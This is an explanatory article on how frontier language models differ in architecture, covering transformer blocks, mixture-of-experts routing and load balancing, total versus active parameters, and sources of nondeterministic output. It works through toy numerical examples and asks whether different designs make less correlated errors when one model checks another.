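# Architectural differences among frontier language models, and whether they make errors less alike

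## The parts of a language model, and how two models can differ

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and people call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models. Almost every model with a published design is a transformer, a design that dates to 2017. According to the short history in *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), attention replaced recurrence that year, which let a model draw directly on any position in the text, whereas older recurrent networks had to carry everything forward step by step.

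A model's architecture is the design of its layers and how they connect. Frontier models share most of that design, but since about 2024 their developers have varied parts of it, sometimes substantially, mostly to save memory and computation. Models with different designs may also make different mistakes, which would matter to anyone who uses one model to check another's work.

### From text to vectors

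A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA, released in 2023, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 4, released in 2026, has 262,144. Both are open-weight models, meaning their developers let others download the numbers learned in training.

Each token number then selects one row of a table, the token's embedding. The row is a list of numbers (a vector), and its length is the model's width. The width is 1,024 in a small research model and 6,144 in GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese company z.AI. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole model. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the stream.

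### One token through one block

The layers come in identical blocks, stacked a few dozen deep. If $h$ is a token's vector on entering a block, the block does this:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h'))$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward block (FFN) works on each token alone. RMSNorm (root-mean-square normalisation) divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiplies the result by a learned scale, so that every layer receives numbers of about the same size. Deep models need this because even modest growth at each layer compounds. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), magnitudes in a 128-layer transformer without normalisation would differ by a factor of $10^{30}$ between the first layer and the last, which corresponds to growth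 of about 1.7 times per layer.

For attention, three learned matrices turn each token's normalised vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The update for token $i$ is a weighted average of values:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In matrix form this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. The sums stop at $j = i$, so each token's output depends only on that token and earlier ones.

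In this example with invented numbers, a toy model of width 2 processes the token "barked" in the text "the dog barked". The first entry of a vector is large for nouns and the second is large for verbs, though real models are seldom this tidy. The key and value matrices leave a vector unchanged, the query matrix swaps its two entries, and the learned scale in RMSNorm is 1. "Barked" enters as (1, 7). The root mean square of 1 and 7 is 5, so the normalised vector is (0.2, 1.4) and the query is (1.4, 0.2), which matches nouns best.

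| Token | Vector on entry | Normalised (also key and value) | Dot product with query | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.60 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| dog | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| barked | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

"Dog" gets almost half the weight. The weighted average of the three values is (1.05, 0.69), and adding it to the residual stream gives (2.05, 7.69). The vector for "barked" now contains a little information about who barked.

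Next comes the feed-forward block. Most current models use a gated version, for which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x]$$

The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so one copy of the input controls how much of the other gets through. In the toy model, the gate and up matrices leave their input unchanged, and the down matrix swaps the two entries. Normalising (2.05, 7.69) gives (0.36, 1.37), and applying SiLU to that gives (0.21, 1.09). Multiplying by (0.36, 1.37) gives (0.08, 1.49), which the down matrix swaps to (1.49, 0.08). Adding this to (2.05, 7.69) gives (3.54,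 7.77), the token's vector when it leaves the block.

Real blocks do the same with larger matrices and several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries. The smallest Llama-style model in the paper on orthogonality constraints has 24 layers, 16 heads and a feed-forward block three times as wide as the residual stream. These sizes give about 4.2 million parameters per layer in attention and 9.4 million in the feed-forward block, so the feed-forward blocks hold roughly 63% of the model's 360 million parameters. Because that share is so large, mixture-of-experts models can save a lot of computation by sending each token to only a few of many feed-forward blocks.

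The toy example left out word order. "Dog the barked" would have given the last token exactly the same numbers. Most models repair this with rotary position embeddings, usually shortened to RoPE, which turn the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. For one pair of coordinates, the model turns the query at position $m$ through $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ through $n\theta$. If $\varphi$ was the angle between them before, their dot product becomes

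$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\varphi + (m-n)\theta)$$

which depends on the distance $m - n$ and not on where in the text the two tokens stand. Different pairs of coordinates turn at different speeds, so some are sensitive to the order of neighbouring words and others to distances of thousands of tokens.

### Writing one token at a time

After the last block, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the toy model has just this one block and three candidate words, whose rows in the output matrix are (1, 1) for "loudly", (0, 1) for "at" and (1, 0) for "dog". The probabilities are then 55% for "loudly", 30% for "at" and 15% for "dog".

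The program picks a token, say "loudly", appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. It predicts each token from all the earlier ones and cannot change them.

Each new run would repeat much of the previous one. A token never draws on later tokens, so the keys and values of "the", "dog" and "barked" stay the same whatever follows. The model therefore stores them in the KV cache and computes the query, key and value of only the newest token. To write 1,000 tokens from a one-token prompt, the model would pass 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens through the stack without a cache, but only 1,000 with one.

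The cache takes up a lot of memory. In *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of diagrams and fact sheets for open models, Raschka estimates that the cache of a 33-billion-parameter Llama-style model from October 2026 grows by 208 KiB per token. At that model's full context of 524,288 tokens, the cache for a single conversation would take up 104 GiB. Most recent changes to attention are meant to reduce this memory use.

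### What nearly all open models share

Raschka (2025) begins *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, an article that goes through the open models one by one and was last updated in April 2026, by observing that OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek V3, from the end of 2024, look surprisingly alike when drawn side by side. Between the two, rotary positions replaced learned ones, gated feed-forward blocks replaced ungated ones, and attention came to need less memory. Both models are still stacks of repeated blocks, each with attention, a feed-forward part and residual additions around both.

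*transformer architectures*, a blog survey of 53 models from 2017 to 2025, also found that models from 2023 on commonly use RMSNorm before each part of the block, rotary positions, gated feed-forward layers and few or no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output). According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), the LLaMA family and most other open-weight models since 2023, including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, use RMSNorm.

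The code also suggests that many models have similar designs. Türkoğlu went through the language models in Hugging Face's transformers library, the standard collection of reference implementations, and counted those that take at least two of three core blocks (attention, feed-forward and the decoder layer that joins them) from another model. In 2023 the count was 2 of 15 new architectures; in 2025 it was 39 of 48. Llama is the most common source, with 80 blocks reused in 47 architectures. The attention code of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines and a switch that is off by default. However, around 2024 the library's developers began to write new models as edits of old ones, and Türkoğlu does not try to separate that practice from real similarity of design. A small difference in code can also have a large effect.

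It is less clear why so many groups settled on one recipe. The recipe may simply be good, but the blog survey also points to fast ready-made software for exactly these components, and to the habit of copying an influential released model. If these factors influenced the choice, agreement among developers is weaker evidence of quality than it looks.

There are exceptions, especially among the newest models. In Raschka's gallery, Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, uses a learned bias for relative position instead of rotation, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B has feed-forward blocks with no gate. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. Tencent's Hy4 carries four residual streams instead of one. But of the 138 entries Raschka counts in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, only xLSTM 7B has no self-attention layer.

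### Architecture, training and weights

Two models can have different architectures. They can also share an architecture but be trained differently, or share both architecture and training and still end up with different weights.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights a little after each batch to make the right token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model further. Türkoğlu describes a 2022 method that fine-tunes the model first on demonstrations and then on human judgements of its outputs. Models can therefore differ in the text they were trained on, its amount and order, the optimiser, and every part of post-training.

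Two models' weights can differ even when all of that is the same. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs that start from different numbers end with different weights. The two models may give much the same answers on average but still disagree on particular questions.

Models in use differ in several of these ways at once. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) includes GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, two small models popular in research. Both have 12 layers and a width of 768, and neither had any post-training. But GPT-2 Small has learned position embeddings and was trained on a collection of web text, while Pythia-160M has rotary ones and was trained on The Pile, a different collection. If the two make different mistakes, we can't tell from this pair alone whether the position embeddings or the training data caused the difference. Pairs of newer models differ in far more ways.

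Developers' own reports often don't isolate the effect of each change they describe. Türkoğlu sampled 40 of them and found 73 claims of something new in the architecture or training. Only 19 came with a comparison that added the new part and held model size, data and token count fixed. Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements, so the figures may be somewhat off. Architecture may also matter less than other differences between models. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a review from June 2026, developers have changed the basic design less than they have changed the size of their models, the text they train on and the way they align them.

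### Two meanings of "same architecture"

When people say that two models have the same architecture, they may mean that both use the same block design or that one model descends from the other. These meanings are easy to confuse.

Raschka found that Mistral 3 Large, from the French company Mistral, uses the architecture of DeepSeek V3 with half as many experts, each twice as large. He thinks Mistral probably trained the model from scratch, since it has its own tokenizer. That inference is reasonable, but Mistral published no technical report that would confirm it. Soofi S, a German-English model from July 2026, is a clearer example of a shared design with separate training. Its developers trained the unmodified design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens, so the two models have the same architecture but no weights in common.

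Two models can also be related by lineage, which covers fine-tuning, other reuse of weights, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Nous Research made its Arete 27B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, so Arete began with all of Qwen's weights and any errors Qwen had learned.

A model can be derived from another and still have a different architecture. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, post-trained Kimi K3.1 Pro from its earlier Kimi K3 and converted 24 attention layers to a sparser type in the process. Judged by architecture, the two Kimi models would look further apart than Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano do, although they are much closer in origin.

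### The hope

Suppose a law firm has one model summarise an 80-page supply contract and a second model check the summary. Page 3 sets payment at 30 days, but an amendment on page 78 changes it to 45. The first model keeps only a compressed record of what it has read, loses the amendment, and gives 30 days in the summary. The second model has a different design that stores the text in another way, so it may still have page 78 available and flag the error. People mix architectures in the hope that different designs fail on different inputs, so that one model can catch what another misses.

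Even if the two models store text very differently, both may let the amendment pass because they learned from similar contracts that 30 days is the usual term.

Suppose two models each get the payment term wrong in 10 of 100 contracts when working alone. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 contract. If they err on the same contracts, both will be wrong on all 10, and the check will catch none of the errors. The overlap for a real pair can be anywhere from 0 to 10 contracts, and architecture is only one of the things that might affect it.

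## Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

In the toy model, "barked" passed through the layer's only feed-forward block, as every other token would. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token in this way, so extra capacity requires extra arithmetic. In the 360-million-parameter model described earlier, doubling the feed-forward blocks would raise the work per token by roughly 63%.

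A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward block in most layers with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a small learned router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers can therefore add experts, and so parameters, with almost no increase in computation per token. Training determines which tokens each expert receives, and nobody assigns it a subject such as law or chemistry, as the name might suggest.

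### One token through an MoE layer

The scheme below comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model that many later developers copied. Let $x$ be the token's normalised vector as it reaches the layer. Every expert $i$ has a learned vector $e_i$ of the same length, and the router gives the expert a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x\cdot e_i}}$$

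The router keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and rescales those scores so that they sum to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\in S}s_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\in S} g_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

Take "barked" again. After attention its normalised vector was (0.36, 1.37). Suppose the layer now has four experts and $k = 2$, with these invented vectors:

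| Expert | Learned vector | Dot product with (0.36, 1.37) | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −1.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1.6) | 2.19 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −0.36 | 0.41 | 0 |

Let expert 3 be the feed-forward block from the earlier example, which turned this input into (1.49, 0.08). Expert 1 is the same block without the final swap, so it gives (0.08, 1.49). The weighted sum is (0.93, 0.64), and adding it to the residual stream at (2.05, 7.69) gives (2.98, 8.33). The computer does not use the matrices of experts 2 and 4.

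An expert that isn't chosen contributes nothing. Expert 4 scored 0.41 and was left out, but if a slightly different sentence had raised its score above expert 1's, it would have replaced expert 1 entirely. A smooth change in the input can therefore cause a jump in the output, which can affect how a deployed model behaves.

### Load balancing

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router learns to send it even more, and the others stay untrained. Researchers call this routing collapse. Uneven routing also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips, and the chips with rarely used experts sit idle while the others finish.

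The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven traffic that the developer adds to the ordinary prediction error. One version is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha\sum_i f_i P_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{N}{kT}\times(\text{number of tokens sent to expert } i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $T$ the number of tokens and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. $P_i$ is expert $i$'s average score, after scaling each token's scores to sum to 1. If tokens are spread evenly across the experts, every $f_i$ equals 1. Suppose 100 tokens each go to two of four experts, which receive 80, 60, 40 and 20 tokens, and the average scaled scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The values of $f_i$ are then 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the sum is 1.20, compared with 1.00 for an even spread. To reduce the penalty, the optimiser lowers the scores of the overloaded experts most.

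The penalty works, but it changes the scores for a reason unrelated to predicting text, and according to the V3 report a large penalty hurts the model's performance. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias $b_i$. The router picks the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, but still computes the weights $g_i$ from $s_i$ alone. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount (0.001 for most of V3's training) and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. In the toy layer, if expert 1 were always overloaded and expert 4 always underloaded, the biases would close the gap of 0.19 between their scores after about 95 steps. "Barked" would then go to experts 3 and 4, with weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

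DeepSeek tested the bias method against the auxiliary loss at two model sizes. In the larger pair, with 228.7 billion parameters, the model using the bias method scored 46.3 on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 40.2 for the model using the auxiliary loss. It scored slightly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with 67.2 compared with 68.3. At both sizes, the bias method gave a slightly lower average prediction error on held-out text. Its advantage looks real but modest. V3 also kept a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

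The bias method can also fail. The American start-up Arcee AI built Trinity Large, an open model of about 400 billion parameters with 256 experts per layer, four of which process each token. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, some experts dropped out of use in early training runs and the model stopped improving. Arcee blamed the fixed step, which corrected slight and severe overloads by the same amount and made the experts' loads oscillate. Its engineers made the corrections proportional to the imbalance and smoothed them over time. They were in a hurry and introduced five other stabilising measures at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the new rule helped.

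Routing can destabilise training in another way. V3's training ran smoothly, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its successors, describes repeated sudden spikes in the training error. The developers traced these to extreme values in the MoE layers, which routing seemed to make worse. One of their two fixes computes the routing for each batch some steps in advance, using older weights. It adds about 20% to the training time while active, so the system turns it on only after a spike. The developers say they do not fully understand why it works.

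### Total and active parameters

An MoE model has two parameter counts. The total count includes every parameter the computer must store, and the active count includes only those the model uses to process any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones.

DeepSeek-V3's published dimensions roughly reproduce its reported 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active parameters per token. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 entries, or about 44 million parameters. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers with 257 experts each, so the experts hold about 656 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts per MoE layer, or about 0.4 billion parameters, which makes 23 billion over 58 layers. Every token also uses the remaining 14.5 billion parameters (attention, embeddings and three dense layers), so the active total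 is about 37.5 billion. If DeepSeek left out the input embedding table, which has about 0.9 billion entries, the active total would be 36.6 billion, which rounds to 37.

Whether a developer counts input embeddings as active parameters matters more in small models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an MoE model with 31.7 billion parameters. It reports 3.31 billion active parameters without the input embeddings, which is NVIDIA's convention, and 3.75 billion with them, or 13% more.

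Mixture-of-experts models also use a larger share of their parameters than of their experts, because attention and the other shared parts are always in use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls these shares the parameter activation ratio and the expert activation ratio. V3 selects 8 of 256 experts, or 3.1%, but uses 5.5% of its parameters. Shared parts make up more of the Indian model, which selects 4.7% of its experts and uses 10.4% of its parameters.

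Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine most of the arithmetic per token. The two can differ widely. Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, has 119 billion total parameters and 6 billion active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*. *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a deployment guide for the vLLM serving software, gives the active figure as 6.5 billion and recommends two of NVIDIA's B200 or H200 data-centre chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights take about 119 GB. A dense model with 6.5 billion parameters would do similar work per token, but its weights would take 6.5 GB, which fits on many laptops.

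Mistral Large 4, one of the largest open models, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). The company released the weights on 29 October 2026, together with a quantised version, which stores each number in fewer bits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the quantised version runs on four B200 or B300 chips. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone would take up 525 GB.

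The extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, most of which are idle for any given token, probably help mainly by storing knowledge. DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion, and compared the base models. Pro scored 55.2 and Flash 30.1 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, but they scored 92.6 and 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek attributes Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller parameter count, which is plausible. But Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters (49 billion against 13 billion), so the comparison can't separate the effect of storing more parameters from that of doing more computation.

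### Where MoE designs differ

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common design for large MoE models. The router picks the top $k$ of many small experts for each token, sometimes alongside an expert that every token uses, and the developer balances the load across experts with a bias or a penalty. The numbers vary a good deal among models with this design. Developers of closed models seldom publish them, so the table covers only open-weight models, with DeepSeek-V3 as the starting point. "Expert width" is the inner dimension of one expert's feed-forward block.

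| Model | Total | Active | Active share | Routed experts used per token | Expert width | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671B | 37B | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (2025) | 30B | 3.3B | 11% | 8 of 128 | 768 | none |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04T | 32.6B | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | 2,048 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284B | 13B | 4.6% | 6 of 256 | 2,048 | 1 |
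| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6T | 49B | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 3,072 | 1 |
| A.X K2 (August 2026) | 688B | 33B | 4.8% | 8 of 256 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Indic-first model (October 2026) | 31.7B | 3.3B | 10.4% | 6 of 128 | 1,856 | 1, twice as wide |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 1.05T | 52B | 5.0% | – | – | – |

Mistral's model page gives no expert count for Large 4 and describes its design only as "granular", meaning many small experts.

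Mixture-of-experts models differ in the number and size of their experts. Older designs used a few large ones, such as the eight in Grok 2.5, xAI's main model in 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, uses 4 of its 32 experts for each token, and each expert has a width of 2,880. Qwen3 30B-A3B has nearly the same number of active parameters but uses 8 of 128 experts, each with a width of 768.

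Part of the argument for many small experts is that they give the router more combinations to choose from, which lets the layer fit its computation more closely to each token. With four experts and $k = 2$, the router can choose among 6 pairs. Splitting each expert in half and doubling $k$ gives it 70 sets of four, with the same parameters and the same arithmetic. At V3's scale, choosing 8 of 256 experts allows about 410 trillion sets, while choosing 4 of 128 experts twice the size would allow about 10.7 million. According to the survey, though, designs with up to a million experts remain impractical because fetching weights and doing many tiny matrix multiplications takes too long.

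Some choices have more mundane reasons. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small model with 64 experts per layer and 8 in use. Its developers wanted about 3 billion active parameters for good reasoning, a total size that fit their training budget, and an original configuration.

A shared expert is one that every token uses, regardless of routing. V3's layers add its output to the weighted sum of the eight routed experts' outputs. According to Raschka, a 2022 paper on DeepSpeed-MoE found that shared experts improved results, probably because the routed experts then don't each have to learn the same common patterns. Alibaba dropped the shared expert from Qwen3. Junyang Lin, one of the model's developers, told Raschka that the improvement had not been significant enough and that the team worried about slower inference, but added, "No straight answer to this question honestly." Qwen3-Next, released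 a few months later, again has a shared expert, along with 512 routed ones.

DeepSeek-V3's first three layers are dense, and z.AI's GLM-4.5 copied this. Raschka's explanation is that the router's choices are unstable early on and could disturb the basic features that later layers depend on. DeepSeek-V4 has MoE layers from the start, but the first three replace the learned router with a fixed formula (a hash function) applied to the token's number in the vocabulary, so "barked" goes to the same six experts in every text. Meta's Llama 4 alternates dense and MoE layers throughout.

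Several developers have added experts without adding work per token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 256 routed experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, and the same 33 billion active parameters. The share of parameters active for each token fell from 5.5% in DeepSeek's V3 to 3.1% in V4-Pro, and from 6.1% in Mistral's Large 3 to 5.0% in Large 4. Models' total sizes are still growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*, compared with about one trillion for Kimi K2.

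MoE models from different companies differ mostly in the number and size of their experts, while the layer itself does the same thing in each. They therefore offer less variety than they seem to for anyone hoping to pair unlike models. Lin's answer also suggests that at least some of these design choices made little measurable difference to quality.

### Models that stay dense

Dense models are now used mainly at smaller sizes. In Mistral's Mistral 3 family, released in December 2025, the models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters are dense, and Large 3, with 675 billion, is an MoE model (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 family, also from 2025, has dense models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and MoE models of 30 and 235 billion. Google kept Gemma 3 dense, at up to 27 billion parameters, and saved memory in its attention layers instead. Meta's 405-billion-parameter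 Llama 3.1, from 2024, was dense, but the newer models of that size in the table all use MoE layers.

Mistral advertises its small dense models on performance for their cost. Raschka's own explanation for Qwen3 is that dense models are simpler to fine-tune, deploy and optimise for different hardware, whereas MoE models suit companies that serve many users at once. Memory explains much of this. A company answering thousands of requests stores one copy of the weights for all of them but does arithmetic for every token, so it benefits from using only a small share of the weights per token. Someone running a model alone on a laptop benefits much less from the memory that the idle experts occupy.

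The Qwen3 family shows the same trade-off at equal memory. Its 32-billion-parameter dense model and 30-billion-parameter MoE model need about the same amount of memory, but the dense model does nearly ten times as much arithmetic per token. The choice between dense and MoE models depends on whether the user is short of memory or time.

When DeepSeek trained V3, it spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 chips in eight machines and limited each token to experts on at most four machines to reduce the traffic between them. The cluster's layout therefore had some influence on which experts a token could reach. V4 dropped this limit. Qwen3-Next also depends heavily on fast links between chips to handle expert traffic, according to NVIDIA's *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture*, although NVIDIA sells those links. A dense model small enough for one chip avoids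 this traffic.

It is harder to establish whether dense and MoE models learn different things. DeepSeek compared the base version of V3 with two dense models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, in its own test framework. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, V3 scored 64.4, Qwen 58.3 and Llama 52.8, although V3 used far fewer parameters per token than either. Llama was slightly better at predicting held-out text. But the three models had different training data, so these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

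A cleaner design holds the active parameters fixed and varies the total, as the smallest set of models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) does. These models all have about 81.8 million active parameters, and their totals run from 81.8 million for the dense model to 764.6 million for an MoE model with 256 experts per layer. Each expert in that MoE model is a quarter of the size of the dense block and each token uses four experts, so both models do the same amount of feed-forward work. The paper reports that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when the training data repeats, memorising more of the particular text they saw at the expense of general patterns. If that holds at larger scales, a dense model and an MoE model trained on the same repeated text could make different mistakes.

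## How expert routing changes what a deployed model does

In an MoE model, a tiny change in a token's vector can change which experts process it. Routing could therefore make these models behave in ways that dense models don't, and users would most easily notice different answers to the same question.

Some variation is deliberate. Before the softmax, the program divides every token's score by a number called the temperature. In the toy model, "loudly", "at" and "dog" had probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, these become 72%, 22% and 6%. At zero, the program takes the most probable token without a random draw, so "loudly" should follow "barked" every time. Commercial services nevertheless return different texts for the same question at temperature zero.

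### Expert capacity

One explanation applies only to MoE models. A server groups tokens from many users' requests into a batch and runs them through the model together. To keep one overloaded expert from holding up the whole batch, some systems set a capacity, the largest number of tokens that an expert may process per batch, and drop the rest. With $T$ tokens in the batch, $N$ experts and $k$ experts per token, the limit is

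$$C = c\,\frac{kT}{N}$$

where $c$, the capacity factor, is 1 if each expert may take exactly an even share.

Suppose the toy layer with four experts receives a batch of 100 tokens and $c$ is 1.2. Each expert can then take 60 tokens. "Barked" should go to experts 1 and 3, but tokens from other people's requests have already filled expert 3. The layer therefore adds only expert 1's share, (0.03, 0.60), and outputs (2.08, 8.29) for the token instead of (2.98, 8.33). With the same output matrix as before, the probability of "loudly" falls from 53% to 51% and that of "at" rises from 33% to 36%. "Loudly" is still more likely, but if the probabilities had been closer, the other requests would have changed the model's choice, and the rest of the text would have continued from a different word.

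A user's own text can fill an expert too. *OpenMoE* (2024), a paper on an early family of open MoE models, gives the example of an expert that mostly handles line breaks. A text that begins with many line breaks fills this expert, which then drops later tokens routed to it. In the 80-page supply contract, experts would be more likely to drop tokens from the amendment on page 78 than from the payment clause on page 3. This weakness would recur in every long document.

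Many newer systems no longer drop tokens. According to *MoEBlaze* (2026), recent work concentrates on dropless routing, which generally gives better models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without a capacity limit. In short trial runs, its developers saw no meaningful difference in quality among capacity factors from 1.0 to 1.5. Dropless training steps initially took about 15% longer than steps with a factor of 1.5, but the gap shrank as the router learned to spread the load.

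Without a limit on how many tokens each expert processes, each token gets its own top $k$ experts whatever else is in the batch, as *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes. Other users' tokens then affect only each expert's workload. However, a server can impose a limit on a model that was trained without one. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes this to save time and reports considerable speed-ups on four MoE models, but *RankLane* (2026) notes that every dropped assignment changes the model's output. Customers of commercial services usually can't tell whether the server imposes a limit.

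### Rounding and batch size

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave an explanation that doesn't involve experts. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round when they add. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The article's example program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

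Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model's output doesn't vary mainly because the parallel cores of a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time, though many people blame this. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row, and the operations that a language model needs to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first.

A model's numerical results depend on the size of the batch. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the program may split one sum among several cores to keep them busy, then combine the subtotals, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the number of requests they send can alter a result even if no expert ever drops a token.

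To measure the effect, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the routines for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

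This supports the rounding explanation. The replacement routines didn't address expert capacity, so if the server had been dropping tokens according to what else was in the batch, some variation should have remained. But the test covered only one prompt on one serving program, vLLM, and a server that does limit expert capacity could still vary because it drops tokens. The article also doesn't mention that its test model is an MoE model, and the company didn't repeat the test on a dense model, so we can't tell how much of the variation passed through the router.

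Dense models vary as well, because they use the same three operations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can noticeably change a model's answers. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

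Providers could remove this variation, but their models would run more slowly. With the dense Qwen3-8B, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies by default and 42 seconds with the improved fixed-order routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, another serving program.

### When training and serving choose different experts

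Rounding errors can also change which expert processes a token. When the load-balancing biases give experts 1 and 4 of the toy layer equal scores for "barked", an error in the last digit decides which of them processes it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens between two programs that run the same model. This matters in reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model writes answers, a checker scores them, and the optimiser makes the tokens of good answers more probable. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast serving program and compute the update with a separate training program. The method assumes that both programs give each token the same probability.

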